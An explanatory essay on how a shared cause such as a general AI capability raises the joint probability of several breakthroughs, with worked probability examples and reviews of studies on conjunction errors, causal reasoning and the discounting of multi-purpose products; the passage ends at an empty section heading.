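# How people judge whether one general capability could yield many separate breakthroughs, and what this does to forecasts of transformative AI

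## What is being judged, and how a shared cause changes the odds

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who forecast it usually predict several changes, such as cures for several diseases, new materials, proofs of old mathematical conjectures and faster economic growth. They tend to attribute all of these to one source, a machine that can reason well in any field. Judging such a forecast requires estimating both how likely the machine is and how much would follow from it, and the two judgments are easy to confuse.

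A general capability is an ability, such as reasoning or doing research, that can be applied in many fields. A breakthrough is an advance in one field large enough for forecasters to treat as a separate event, such as a cure or the proof of a famous conjecture. Psychologists do not seem to have asked people in an experiment whether one general capability could yield many separate breakthroughs. Most of the evidence on how people judge this comes from similar judgments, and it applies only to the extent that they are similar. The probability theory is better established than this evidence.

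### The claim in its best-known forms

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and still runs it as part of Google, gives the shortest version of the idea. The company's business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published with a transcript, Hassabis recalled taking this plan to venture capitalists in Britain: "And people were quite confused. But we really meant it." Solving intelligence meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Everything else meant, at first, the big questions in science and medicine, and Hassabis now adds productivity and much besides. He expected one machine to do all this because a sufficiently general learning system would be a general purpose technology, with uses in almost any field.

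The investors' confusion is only suggestive. They may have balked at how much DeepMind was promising, but a backer in 2010 could just as well have doubted step one. They would have had some reason to, since Hassabis remembers months in which DeepMind's early system could not win a single point at the video game Pong.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a much longer statement in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He sets aside the question of when powerful AI will arrive and asks what would happen in the five to ten years after it does. The AI he assumes outperforms Nobel Prize winners across most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, directs laboratory equipment and people through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

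Based on that assumption, he predicts that biology and medicine will make as much progress in 5 to 10 years as human researchers would have made in 50 to 100, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects this to include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan. He applies the same ratio to neuroscience, and so to most mental illness. But even he, a leading proponent, does not expect the capability to bring equal progress in every field, and he is less confident about economic development and politics. He considers 20% annual growth in poor countries a dream scenario that people would have to work for, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor democracy or peace.

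Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years after the discoveries first became possible. He infers that a shortage of talent limits progress. On this view, a machine that supplied more talent would lead to more tools, and each tool would help against many diseases.

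### Separate miracles or a single supposition

Amodei expects his vision to strike many people as "an absurd fantasy". They might reach that verdict by judging each item on his list separately. Eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's and doubling the lifespan would each be astonishing. If a listener thinks of them as separate miracles, each added item makes the whole forecast less believable.

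Another listener hears one supposition, the machine, followed by its consequences. The machine is the astonishing part, and once this listener grants it, a longer list of consequences makes the forecast only a little harder to believe. This listener may still think the forecast improbable, but for a different reason, which is that the machine may never arrive.

A similar divide appears in arguments about the dangers of AI. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Jack Rabuck on a four-hour interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill humanity. The interviewer kept calling that conclusion "wild". Rabuck thought the word meant both "bad" and "complex", where a complex outcome is one that requires a series of things to happen and fails if any of them doesn't. As Rabuck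 understood him, Yudkowsky thought survival was the complex outcome, because it needed many things to go right, while most paths led to disaster. This is one observer's reading of one conversation, and it concerns catastrophe rather than benefits. Still, the disagreement he describes is easy to miss, because both speakers had the same outcome in mind and differed over how many separate things had to happen first.

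Bensinger hears a single supposition because of how human abilities evolved. Evolution never selected anyone for skill at astrophysics or category theory, yet humans ended up with mental abilities that "unlock all of these sciences at once". If one change in brains made many sciences possible, a forecast of advances in many sciences need not contain many assumptions. Whether machine ability spreads across fields in the same way is an empirical question. If it doesn't, a listener is right to count each advance as a separate miracle.

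### A worked example

A calculation with round numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic and not as estimates, can illustrate the size of the disagreement. Let C be the arrival of the capability within fifteen years, with a probability of 0.3. Take five breakthroughs of the kind Amodei lists: the elimination of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's, a cure for schizophrenia, a second Green Revolution in farming, and a cheap way to remove carbon from the air. Suppose each has a probability of 0.8 of happening within those fifteen years if C occurs, and 0.1 if it does not.

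The marginal probability of an event is its probability taken alone, whatever else happens. For each breakthrough it is the average over the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The joint probability is the probability that all five events happen. Calculating it from the marginal probabilities requires an assumption about how the events are related. The simplest is independence, which means that learning one event had happened would not change the probabilities of the others. Under that assumption, the joint probability is the product of the marginals, 0.31⁵, which is about 0.003, or roughly 1 in 350.

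But C is a shared cause, a single event that raises the probability of several others at once, so the calculation has to go case by case. If the capability arrives, all five breakthroughs follow with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. If it does not, they all happen anyway with probability 0.1⁵, which is 0.00001. Weighting the two cases gives

0.3 × 0.328 + 0.7 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.098

or about 1 chance in 10. The person who multiplied the marginals was too low by a factor of about 34, with every individual estimate correct.

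The same mistake also understates the chance that none of the five happens. Under independence that chance is 0.69⁵, or about 0.16. With the shared cause it is about 0.41, because the most likely single reason for a breakthrough to fail is that the capability never came, and in that case the others will probably fail too.

| Breakthroughs that happen | Probability if independent | Probability with the shared cause |
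|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | 0.413 |
| 1 | 0.351 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.098 |

If the breakthroughs are independent, middling outcomes are the most likely, with a two-thirds chance of one or two breakthroughs. The shared cause splits the distribution into two peaks, one at the bottom for the world without the capability and one near the top for the world with it. Exactly two breakthroughs is a common outcome in the first column but the least likely in the second.

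Believers can also go wrong here. Someone who treats the five breakthroughs as one event because they share a source would put the chance of all five at 0.31, about three times too high. Even if the capability arrives, each breakthrough still has a one-in-five chance of failing, so all five succeed only about one time in three. A long list of promised benefits therefore deserves some discount for its length, but a far smaller one than if the benefits were independent.

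The word "independent" causes confusion in this debate because it has two meanings. Amodei writes that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent, meaning that nobody needs to finish one before starting another, so many can go forward in parallel. But on his account they are heavily dependent in the probabilistic sense, because one machine makes all of them more likely.

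The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the structure its standard form in a book published in 1956, after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), a common cause C of two events A and B must meet four conditions. A and B must be independent of each other given that C occurred, and also given that it did not. A must be more probable with C than without it, and so must B. Together, these conditions guarantee that the probability of A and B both occurring is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Reichenbach called the first two conditions "screening off", meaning that once an observer knows whether C occurred, learning whether A occurred gives no further information about B.

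His example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food has a 10% chance of being tainted, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if it is and a 10% chance if it is not. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but the shared cause raises this to 7.3%. Assuming independence is thus wrong by a factor of 2.5, even with only two events and a rarer cause. The error grows quickly as the list of events gets longer, so it matters a lot for forecasts that name a dozen advances.

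### The average stays where it was

Ignoring the shared cause does not change the expected number of breakthroughs, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, so someone who ignores it need not expect too little from AI. The expected number is five times 0.31, or 1.55, in both columns of the table. Working case by case gives the same answer. There are four breakthroughs on average if the capability arrives and half of one if it does not, and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.55. The same would hold with other probabilities, because expected values add up "even if R,S are dependent" (Meyer, 2013, *Linearity of Expectation*, MIT lecture slides).

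The shared cause changes the spread, which is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the term that dependence between events adds to the variance. In the example, the variance rises from about 1.07 to about 3.13. The course notes *Properties of Expectations/Variances of Sums of RVs* give a simpler case, in which two dice tend to land alike, so double ones and double sixes both become more common while the average total remains seven.

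The independence assumption alone makes a forecaster too confident of a moderate outcome. It lowers the expected number of breakthroughs only if the marginal probabilities are already wrong, which can easily happen. Suppose a cancer specialist uses the record of cancer research to estimate the chance of eliminating most cancer, an Alzheimer's specialist does the same for Alzheimer's, and so do specialists in the other three fields. Each may give a sound estimate of 0.1 for a world without the capability, C, but leave out the chance that C leads to the breakthrough. The expected number then falls from 1.55 to 0.5, and the chance of all five falls to 1 in 100,000. Correcting for dependence won't fix this, because the estimates don't include C at all. The specialists would have to revise them by considering what their own field would look like if C arrived.

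The expected number of breakthroughs determines the expected total benefit only if each breakthrough is worth the same no matter how many others occur. Bensinger thinks that having all the sciences at once is much more powerful than the sum of what each would do. If he is right, the expected benefit also depends on how much the number of breakthroughs varies. Suppose the benefit grows with the square of the number of breakthroughs, so that two are worth four times as much as one. The expected benefit is then about 3.5 times that of a single breakthrough under independence and about 5.5 times with the shared cause, though the expected number of breakthroughs is the same in both cases.

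Skeptics about explosive growth make a similarly structured argument. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes Hassabis's two steps and grants that their order "has powerful appeal". It objects that AI would have to transform every essential sector of the economy and every essential step of innovation, because the slowest ones hold back the rest. Fast growth would then depend on many advances happening together. This is a strong reason for caution, and it also means that the forecast depends on the joint probability, the estimate most distorted by ignoring a shared cause. If a benefit required all five breakthroughs in the example, assuming independence would understate its chance by the full factor of 34.

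### What a first success reveals

The two listeners should also react differently to news. Before anything has happened, a second breakthrough has a probability of 0.31. Now suppose that the first one occurs. On the independence assumption the second stays at 0.31, since the events have nothing to do with each other. With a shared cause, the first success is evidence that the capability has arrived. Of the 0.31 probability that the breakthrough would happen, 0.24 came by way of C, so the probability of C rises from 0.3 to 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or about 0.77. The chance of the second breakthrough then becomes

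0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.1 ≈ 0.64

which is more than double what it was. A second success takes the probability of C to about 0.96 and that of a third breakthrough to about 0.78. After that there is little left to learn, because no amount of good news about C can push the next breakthrough above 0.8. Failures count too. If the period ends without the first breakthrough, a forecaster who has not yet heard about the second should lower its probability from 0.31 to about 0.16.

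None of this makes the inference certain. In the theatre troupe, when both actors are ill, the probability of tainted food is about 0.88. On the other nights when both are ill, they fell ill separately. The inference is stronger the harder the success would have been without the shared cause. Amodei treats AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle for AI in biology, but he adds that it was a narrow tool in a narrow domain. If specialized software could well have produced the first breakthrough on its own, so that its probability without C was 0.6 instead of 0.1, its arrival raises the probability of C only from 0.3 to about 0.36, and that of the next breakthrough only from 0.31 to about 0.35. People who disagree about what a success required can therefore rightly draw very different conclusions from it.

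### Two limits of the model

The example treats the capability as something that either arrives or does not. Real capability may come in degrees, and then a two-way split misses some of the dependence between breakthroughs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a common cause has many possible values, sorting them into two bins will not usually screen off the effects from one another. Suppose that C covers two equally likely levels, a modest one that gives each breakthrough a probability of 0.65 and a strong one that gives it 0.95. The average given C is still 0.8 and the marginal probability still 0.31, but the chance of all five rises from 0.098 to about 0.13, because the strong level tends to produce all of them together. A forecaster who already knows that C has occurred would also keep learning from each success, because each one makes the strong level more likely.

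The other limit is that fields may share a bottleneck as well as a cause. A bottleneck is a step, such as a clinical trial, that limits progress however good the reasoning is. Amodei names several, including the fixed speed at which cells and animals grow and the legal requirements on trials. The example assumes that once capability C arrives, each breakthrough succeeds or fails independently of the others, so C almost always produces at least one. If C arrives, the probability that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. The probability that C arrives and all five fail is 0.3 times that, or about 0.0001.

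Suppose instead that the failures have one source. Every breakthrough must go through slow real-world testing, which has a 0.2 probability of delaying all five beyond the fifteen years; otherwise, all five succeed. Each breakthrough still has a probability of 0.8 given C, and the expected number is still 1.55. But the chance of all five rises to 0.24, and the chance that the capability arrives and produces none of them in time rises from about 0.0001 to 0.06. If whoever chose 0.8 overlooked the testing, that figure must be lowered, which also lowers the expected number.

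## How people combine the chances of linked events

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how people judge several advances from one source, though it would not be hard to design. The experimenter would ask each person for the probability of the capability, the probability of each breakthrough with and without it, and the probability that all the breakthroughs happen, then check whether the last answer fits the others. The closest evidence comes from studies that used bets on marbles, a personality sketch, invented species of shrimp and forecasts of Cold War crises. These tasks share parts of the structure of the AI question, but most participants were students, and none was judging a new technology.

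### Bare lists

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between gambles. The simple gamble was to draw a red marble from a bag that was half red. One alternative was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred this to the simple gamble, although its chance is only 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Another alternative was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most people preferred the simple gamble to this one, although its chance is about 0.52. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a compound event stay too close to the probability of its components, so they overestimate the chance that all of several events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people start from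 a number in front of them, here 0.9 or 0.1, and adjust too little.

The worse gamble's chance of winning was only two percentage points lower, so these choices show the direction of the error but little about its size. The draws were also independent, unlike breakthroughs with a shared cause. In the opening section's example, someone who anchors on the 0.31 chance of a single breakthrough will overestimate the chance of all five, which is about 0.1, and underestimate the chance of at least one, which is 0.59. Someone who multiplies as if the events were independent will underestimate the chance of all five and overestimate the chance of at least one. The two errors can cancel. For example, someone who starts at 0.31 and adjusts down to 0.1 gets the right answer for all five without considering the shared cause.

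Some people seem to average probabilities rather than combine them. Two studies in Carlson and Yates's *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* found that people very often judged "A or B" less likely than one of those events alone, although it can't be. The pattern of errors looked like averaging. Someone who averages would find a list of advances more believable after a likely item is added and less believable after an unlikely one is, even when the question is whether any of them will happen.

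The way a list divides up an event also affects how probable people think the event is. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death due to an accident" covers the same cases as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but people usually give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call listing the cases separately "unpacking". They also found that unpacking the alternative to an event lowers the event's judged probability.

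Both sides of the AI debate can use this effect, knowingly or not. "A cure for cancer, Alzheimer's, schizophrenia or some other major disease" should sound more likely than "a cure for some major disease". A skeptic who lists failed trials, slow regulators and power shortages should make the same cure sound less likely. But the effect applies to the chance that at least one item on a list will happen, so it gives no reason to expect a longer list to make people more confident that every item will happen.

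The theory also has exceptions. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to one. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below one in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

### Stories that supply a cause

The probability that two things are both true can never exceed the probability that one of them is. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed this with a fictional woman, Linda, described as outspoken, very bright and deeply concerned with social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman think people judged each option's probability by how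 well it resembled Linda. When they left out the sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the error.

Their experiments with causes are closer to forecasts about AI. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that Mr. F., a randomly chosen man in a health survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer was wrong, but 58% chose it. When the researchers removed the link by giving the age to an unrelated man, Mr. G., the error rate was only 29% among another 90 people.

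Professional forecasters also gave higher estimates for two events together than for one of them. At a 1982 congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. Students put the chance of a deadly flood somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the chance of a flood of the same size following a California earthquake at 3.1%.

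Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen, and that the higher first probability raises their estimate of the second. In the opening example, the breakthrough has a probability of 0.8 if the capability arrives, but the probability that the capability arrives and the breakthrough follows is 0.24. A reader whose estimate of both happening stays near 0.8 has forgotten to account for the chance that the capability doesn't arrive.

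In the flood and diplomatic crisis examples, nobody gave both estimates, so we can't tell which of the two was wrong. The students who put the flood at 2.2% may have underrated it because they didn't think of an earthquake, while the story reminded the other group of a real possibility. Similarly, someone who raises the odds of preventing Alzheimer's after reading about a machine that could do the research may be correcting an omission. It would be a fallacy if they considered both events together and rated "the machine is built and Alzheimer's is prevented" as more likely than "Alzheimer's is prevented".

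The conjunction fallacy is robust, at least in the original experiments. Tversky and Kahneman gave clinical problems to 103 internists, who 91% of the time rated an unlikely symptom as less probable than that symptom combined with a typical one. When students were asked to bet on a statement about Linda, 56% still chose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller". Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. Asking how many people out of a hundred fit each description, rather than how probable each description is, also greatly reduces the error.

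Some critics argue that participants reason well but read the question differently than intended, for instance by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely, compared with 85% under the original wording. Misreading may explain some of the original errors, but probably not most of them.

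People do notice some links between events. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people think a student is more likely to be in the upper half of the class in both mathematics and physics than in the upper half in one and the lower half in the other. They give no numbers for this, but in their example one ability helps in both subjects, and people seem to take that link into account without prompting.

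### Several effects of one cause

Experiments that teach people about one cause with several effects should show whether they ignore shared causes, and these mostly find the opposite error. Rehder and Burnett (2002), in *Inferring Unobserved Category Features With Causal Knowledge*, taught 54 people about invented categories, such as a species of shrimp. They told a third of the participants that one feature, for example a high level of a neurotransmitter, caused three others, including a long flight response and a high body weight. These participants then saw individual shrimp with one feature hidden and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the shrimp was to have it.

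Once people know that the cause is present, the other effects should not change their rating of a hidden effect, because the effects are linked only through the cause. But the average rating for a hidden effect was 70.5 when the shrimp had the cause and neither of the other effects, 80.9 when it had one of them and 92.8 when it had both. When the cause was absent, the ratings rose from 6.7 to 24.5 to 32.9. Participants who had heard nothing about causes also gave higher ratings to shrimp with more of the typical features. Rehder and Burnett therefore attribute the increase to similarity, since a shrimp that is typical in most respects seems likely to be typical in the remaining one too. By analogy, people may think a fourth medical breakthrough is more likely in a future that already contains three.

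Participants relied on the shared cause when told about it, but they did not pick it up from examples alone. If a shrimp had only one known feature, those told about the cause rated the likelihood of a hidden effect at about 70 when that feature was the cause and about 25 when it was another effect. A separate group was not told about any cause but studied 48 examples in which the features occurred together as the causal account implied. Their ratings were only about 11 points higher when the known feature was the cause than when it was another effect.

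Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, tested whether people still link the effects of a common cause too strongly when they have better information. They gave 51 undergraduates 32 example cases each, which showed how often the cause produced its effects, and paid them for correct answers. The correct probability was 0.75 regardless of the other effect. On average, the students gave 0.77 when the other effect matched the cause and 0.65 when it did not, and 44 of the 51 showed a difference in the same direction. Almost all of the error came from the mismatches. If this carries over to AI, someone who accepts that the capability has arrived would become too pessimistic about the remaining breakthroughs after one failure, but only slightly too optimistic after one success.

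In other studies, the gap between the two estimates has ranged from zero to about 0.2. Rehder's *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning* (2014), which reports five experiments, calls the tendency "small but tenacious". Even a small gap can compound over a long list of breakthroughs. Suppose someone assumes the capability exists and correctly gives the first of five breakthroughs a probability of 0.8, but raises each later one to 0.9 because the earlier ones succeeded. Their estimate for all five is then 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.52, when it should be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

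Whether this is a mistake for AI depends on how much forecasters learn from knowing that the capability has arrived. In the experiments, the cause was either high or low. If AI capability comes in degrees, forecasters are right to keep learning about its strength from each success. Some of what looks like error in the laboratory may be a habit that works well outside it, where people rarely know a cause completely.

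*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) attributes people's habit of linking effects too tightly to limited mental effort. On this theory, people imagine a small number of possible states of the world, starting from those that fit the causal story best. If every link in the story is positive, those are the states in which everything happens or nothing does. A person who stops after a dozen or so steps has imagined too many of these states, and so overestimates how strongly the effects are linked.

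The theory predicts that the error will disappear when no combination of events fits every causal link, and Rehder tested this with 112 students. For some students, a cause promoted two effects, and both of those promoted a fourth event. They rated one effect 9.6 points higher when the other was present, even though they knew whether the cause was present. For other students, one of the four links was negative, so the cause both helped and hindered the final event. Their ratings differed by only about 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

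Rottman and Hastie also tested what people infer when an effect has two possible causes. A patient with a cough may have flu or asthma, and learning that the patient has asthma should make flu less likely, because asthma already explains the cough. In their experiment, the probability of one cause should have been 0.60 when the other was present and 1 when it was absent. The students gave 0.70 and 0.69, so they hardly adjusted for whether the other cause was present. An AI success can likewise come from a general capability or from specialized software. People who reason like these students would give general capability too much credit when they know specialized software was used, and too little when they know it wasn't.

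### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means ignoring that pieces of information, or outcomes, depend on one another. For example, people often hear the same story from several sources and treat each retelling as new evidence. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, the economists Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to form estimates from several messages, which overlapped for some participants. They scored each person on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 among 47 people with overlapping messages and 0.05 among 47 with separate ones. With higher stakes, which nearly doubled average earnings, the median was still 0.65 for overlapping messages. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to zero, although individual scores still varied widely.

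Most participants could do the arithmetic but approached the problem the wrong way, and drawing their attention to the correlation changed their beliefs a lot. This suggests that people can allow for a shared source if someone points it out and the problem is simple enough.

Correlation neglect could make people too confident in AI's benefits or not confident enough, depending on which correlation they overlook. Ten commentators who have all read the same optimistic essay provide little more evidence than one, so a listener who counts all ten will become too confident. Similarly, two cures that rest on the same laboratory tool are weaker evidence of a general capability than two with nothing in common. But if people neglect the correlation between the breakthroughs, they will underestimate the chance of getting all of them. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment tested only how people use information,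 so it supports the prediction of overconfidence much better than the prediction of underestimation.

### Errors from noise

Resemblance and anchoring may not be needed to explain all of these results. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people follow the rules of probability but work from noisy memories. On this account, a person estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting those in which the event happened, and misreads each case with some probability d. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is

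p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d(1 − 2p)

which is closer to one half than p is. With d at 0.1, the chance of all five breakthroughs in the opening example rises from 0.10 to about 0.18, and the chance of at least one falls from 0.59 to 0.57. That is the pattern Bar-Hillel described, and it needs no anchoring.

Noise can also explain part of the heart attack result. If most men who have had heart attacks are over 55, the two probabilities for Mr. F. are close, and a little noise will often reverse their order. The Linda result is harder to explain with noise, because equal noise in both estimates should reverse their order no more than about half the time. An error rate of 85% requires estimates of conjunctions to be noisier than estimates of single events. Bar-Hillel's marble result is harder still to explain, because pulling an estimate of 0.48 toward one half cannot raise it above 0.50.

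Experiments on causal reasoning show a similar pull. Kolvoort and colleagues (2019) list a tendency to answer too close to 50% among the known errors. The effect on a forecast depends on the question. People who directly estimate the chance that every breakthrough on the list happens will tend to go too high, because the true probability is small. They will tend to go too low if they instead estimate each breakthrough's chance assuming the capability has arrived, giving 0.74 rather than 0.8 in this example. Multiplying five such estimates gives 0.22 instead of the correct 0.33.

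### Where to expect doubt and where belief

Which of these errors has the larger effect probably depends on how the forecast is presented. The predictions that follow are inferences from the experiments, and the experimenters did not make them.

A list of breakthroughs with no cause attached should produce the most doubt. Like the students who rated the flood without thinking of an earthquake, listeners would not consider the machine, and would give each breakthrough the same 0.1 as the specialists in the opening example. Strong anchoring could then hide the fact that these estimates are too low. Listeners who did not lower their estimate because the list was long would put the chance of all five happening at 0.1, which happens to be about right, but they would still expect only a third as many breakthroughs as they should.

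Naming the cause should correct much of this, since Rehder and Burnett's participants relied heavily on the cause once they had been told about it. The remaining error would be to link the breakthroughs too closely, and it should be clearest when people get news, especially of a failure.

People are most likely to overestimate the probability of a vivid story when it names a cause. An essay like Amodei's assumes that the machine will exist, so a reader who wants a forecast from it has to account for the chance that it never will. The professionals in Istanbul did not handle a similar step well. The effect of a vivid account of several cures that never mentions what they have in common is harder to predict, because the detail should make each cure more believable, but the combination may still look like a coincidence.

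People may link AI breakthroughs less strongly when a story includes advances that hinder each other. In Rehder's experiment, making one of four links negative removed most of the excess linking. Readers could therefore judge each cure more separately in a scenario where AI designs so many drugs that clinical trials become overloaded than in one where every advance helps the next.

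## Why one means with many uses is judged less effective at each

Naming the machine behind a list of breakthroughs should make each one more believable. But the listener also learns that one tool is supposed to do many jobs, and people often rate such a tool lower at each job than a tool that does only that job. Researchers have described two mechanisms that could cause this, mostly in studies of foods and household products. If either applies to AI, it would lower the chance people give each breakthrough once the capability has arrived, which is 0.8 in the opening example.

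### Weaker links in memory

Goal dilution is the tendency to judge a means less effective for one goal because it also serves others. A means is anything a person can use to reach a goal, such as a food or a trip to the library. Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Arie Kruglanski proposed the idea in 2007, and Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues explain how it works in *Counterfinality* (2018). People store goals and means in memory as a network of linked ideas. The more links an idea has, the weaker each one becomes, so learning a second use for something weakens its link to the first. People then judge how well the means works by the strength of the link.

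In one of the 2007 experiments, some people read that eating tomatoes helps prevent cancer, while others read that it helps prevent both cancer and a degenerative eye disease. StartupNation's *The Surprising Behavioral Science That Built Five Guys*, a marketing article, reports secondhand that the first group rated tomatoes 12% more effective against cancer. That difference is much smaller than the theory's simplest version implies. If the links between a means and its goals had a fixed total strength, shared equally, and ratings were proportional to the strength of each link, adding a second goal would halve the rating.

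Even a small discount would compound over a list of breakthroughs, though. Dividing the 0.8 by 1.12 gives 0.71, which lowers the chance of all five breakthroughs given the capability from 0.33 to 0.19. This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats a rating of effectiveness as if it were a probability.

Two other results fit the memory explanation better than the tomato result does. Zhang and colleagues asked people to list things they could accomplish at the library, and asked one group to add two goals they could not accomplish there. That group rated going to the library as more effective. The researchers also found that strengthening the link between a means and an added goal made people rate the means as less effective for the original goal.

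An extra benefit can put off people who have no use for it. Chicago Booth's *Multiple Goals*, a short course video, describes a study in which advertising ice cream as kosher made it less appealing to people who did not keep kosher. They seem to have preferred ice cream that served only one purpose.

If an added benefit weakens a means' link to the main goal, an added drawback might strengthen it. Schumpe and colleagues asked 96 Americans with tattoos why they had got one, how much it had hurt and how well it had served its purpose. Those who remembered more pain tended to rate the tattoo as more effective (r = 0.42). But people who have put up with pain may want to believe it was worthwhile, so the researchers also showed 49 students a mouthwash with one of two slogans, "No burn - still kills the germs" or "It burns – but it kills the germs". The second slogan made the mouthwash's drawback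 seem worse, and students who thought the drawback was worse tended to rate the mouthwash as more effective.

These results could come from inference rather than links in memory. Klein (2011), in *The Augmentation Effect*, suggests that people infer that a means with a serious drawback must be especially good at its main purpose, since presumably nobody would use it otherwise.

### Expecting products to balance out

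The other mechanism is compensatory reasoning, the assumption that something good at many things must be worse at each. Chernev (2007), in *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?*, tested this with 227 Northwestern University students, who saw two or three products of the same type, such as toothpaste, laundry detergent or cold medicine. One toothpaste prevented cavities, another whitened teeth, and an all-in-one did both. The labels described each feature in the same words on every product that had it. The students rated every product on both features from 1 to 9.

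Students who saw all three products rated the all-in-one 6.21 on the first feature and 6.31 on the second, while they rated the specialized products 7.59 and 7.43 on their own features. Other students saw only two of the products, and their ratings make it clearer when people discount an all-in-one product.

| Product and what it appeared with | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| All-in-one, with the specialist in that feature | 6.23 | 6.37 |
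| All-in-one, with the other specialist | 7.24 | 7.09 |
| Specialist in that feature, with the all-in-one | 7.55 | 7.47 |
| Specialist in that feature, with the other specialist | 7.10 | 6.74 |

The all-in-one's rating on a feature fell by 0.7 to 1 point when it was next to the specialist in that feature. The specialist's rating rose by about half a point on one feature and 0.7 on the other. When an all-in-one was present, each specialist scored lower on the feature it did not advertise.

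Chernev argues that this happens because people expect the products in a set to be about equally good overall. An all-in-one product that matched each specialized product at its own job would be better overall, so people rate it lower at each job and rate the specialized products higher. They can do this because a label such as "prevents cavities" doesn't specify how well a toothpaste does it.

If this explanation is right, the discount should shrink when the all-in-one has some other visible weakness. Chernev tested one such weakness, a higher price. Before the ratings, he asked some of the students which product they expected to cost the most. Those who named the all-in-one rated it only about 0.55 points below the specialists in the three-product sets, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 points among students he had not asked about price. But the students chose their own answers, and those who already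 thought highly of the all-in-one may have named it for that reason.

A second experiment, with 74 students, removed this problem by stating the prices. When all three products cost the same, the all-in-one scored 1.5 points below the specialist on one feature and 1.3 below on the other. When it cost more, for example $9.99 instead of $7.99 for detergent, the gaps fell to 0.5 and 0.6. Students also chose the all-in-one more often, 74% of the time instead of 54%, even though it was now the most expensive. People often treat a high price as a sign of quality, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a similar price increase raised the specialists' ratings only about half as much.

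### Telling the two apart

The mechanisms differ most clearly when people judge a cure-all by itself. Goal dilution can occur without a rival, since an extra use is enough to weaken the link between the means and each goal, but compensatory reasoning, as Chernev describes it, requires a specialist for comparison. Participants in the tomato study judged only tomatoes, so the result favors goal dilution.

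In Chernev's ratings, however, a second use apparently did not make the all-in-one seem less effective, although goal dilution predicts that it should. The all-in-one scored 7.24 and 7.09 on the two features when the specialist in that feature was absent, and the specialists scored 7.10 and 6.74 when the all-in-one was absent. Neither mechanism explains both sets of results, so people may rely on each in different circumstances.

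The effect of a drawback can't separate the two theories, because both predict higher ratings. Under goal dilution, the drawback strengthens the link to the main goal, and under compensatory reasoning, it restores the balance between products. A better test would be to tell people that some products in the set are better overall than others, which should weaken compensatory reasoning without changing goal dilution.

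### Worth more in total

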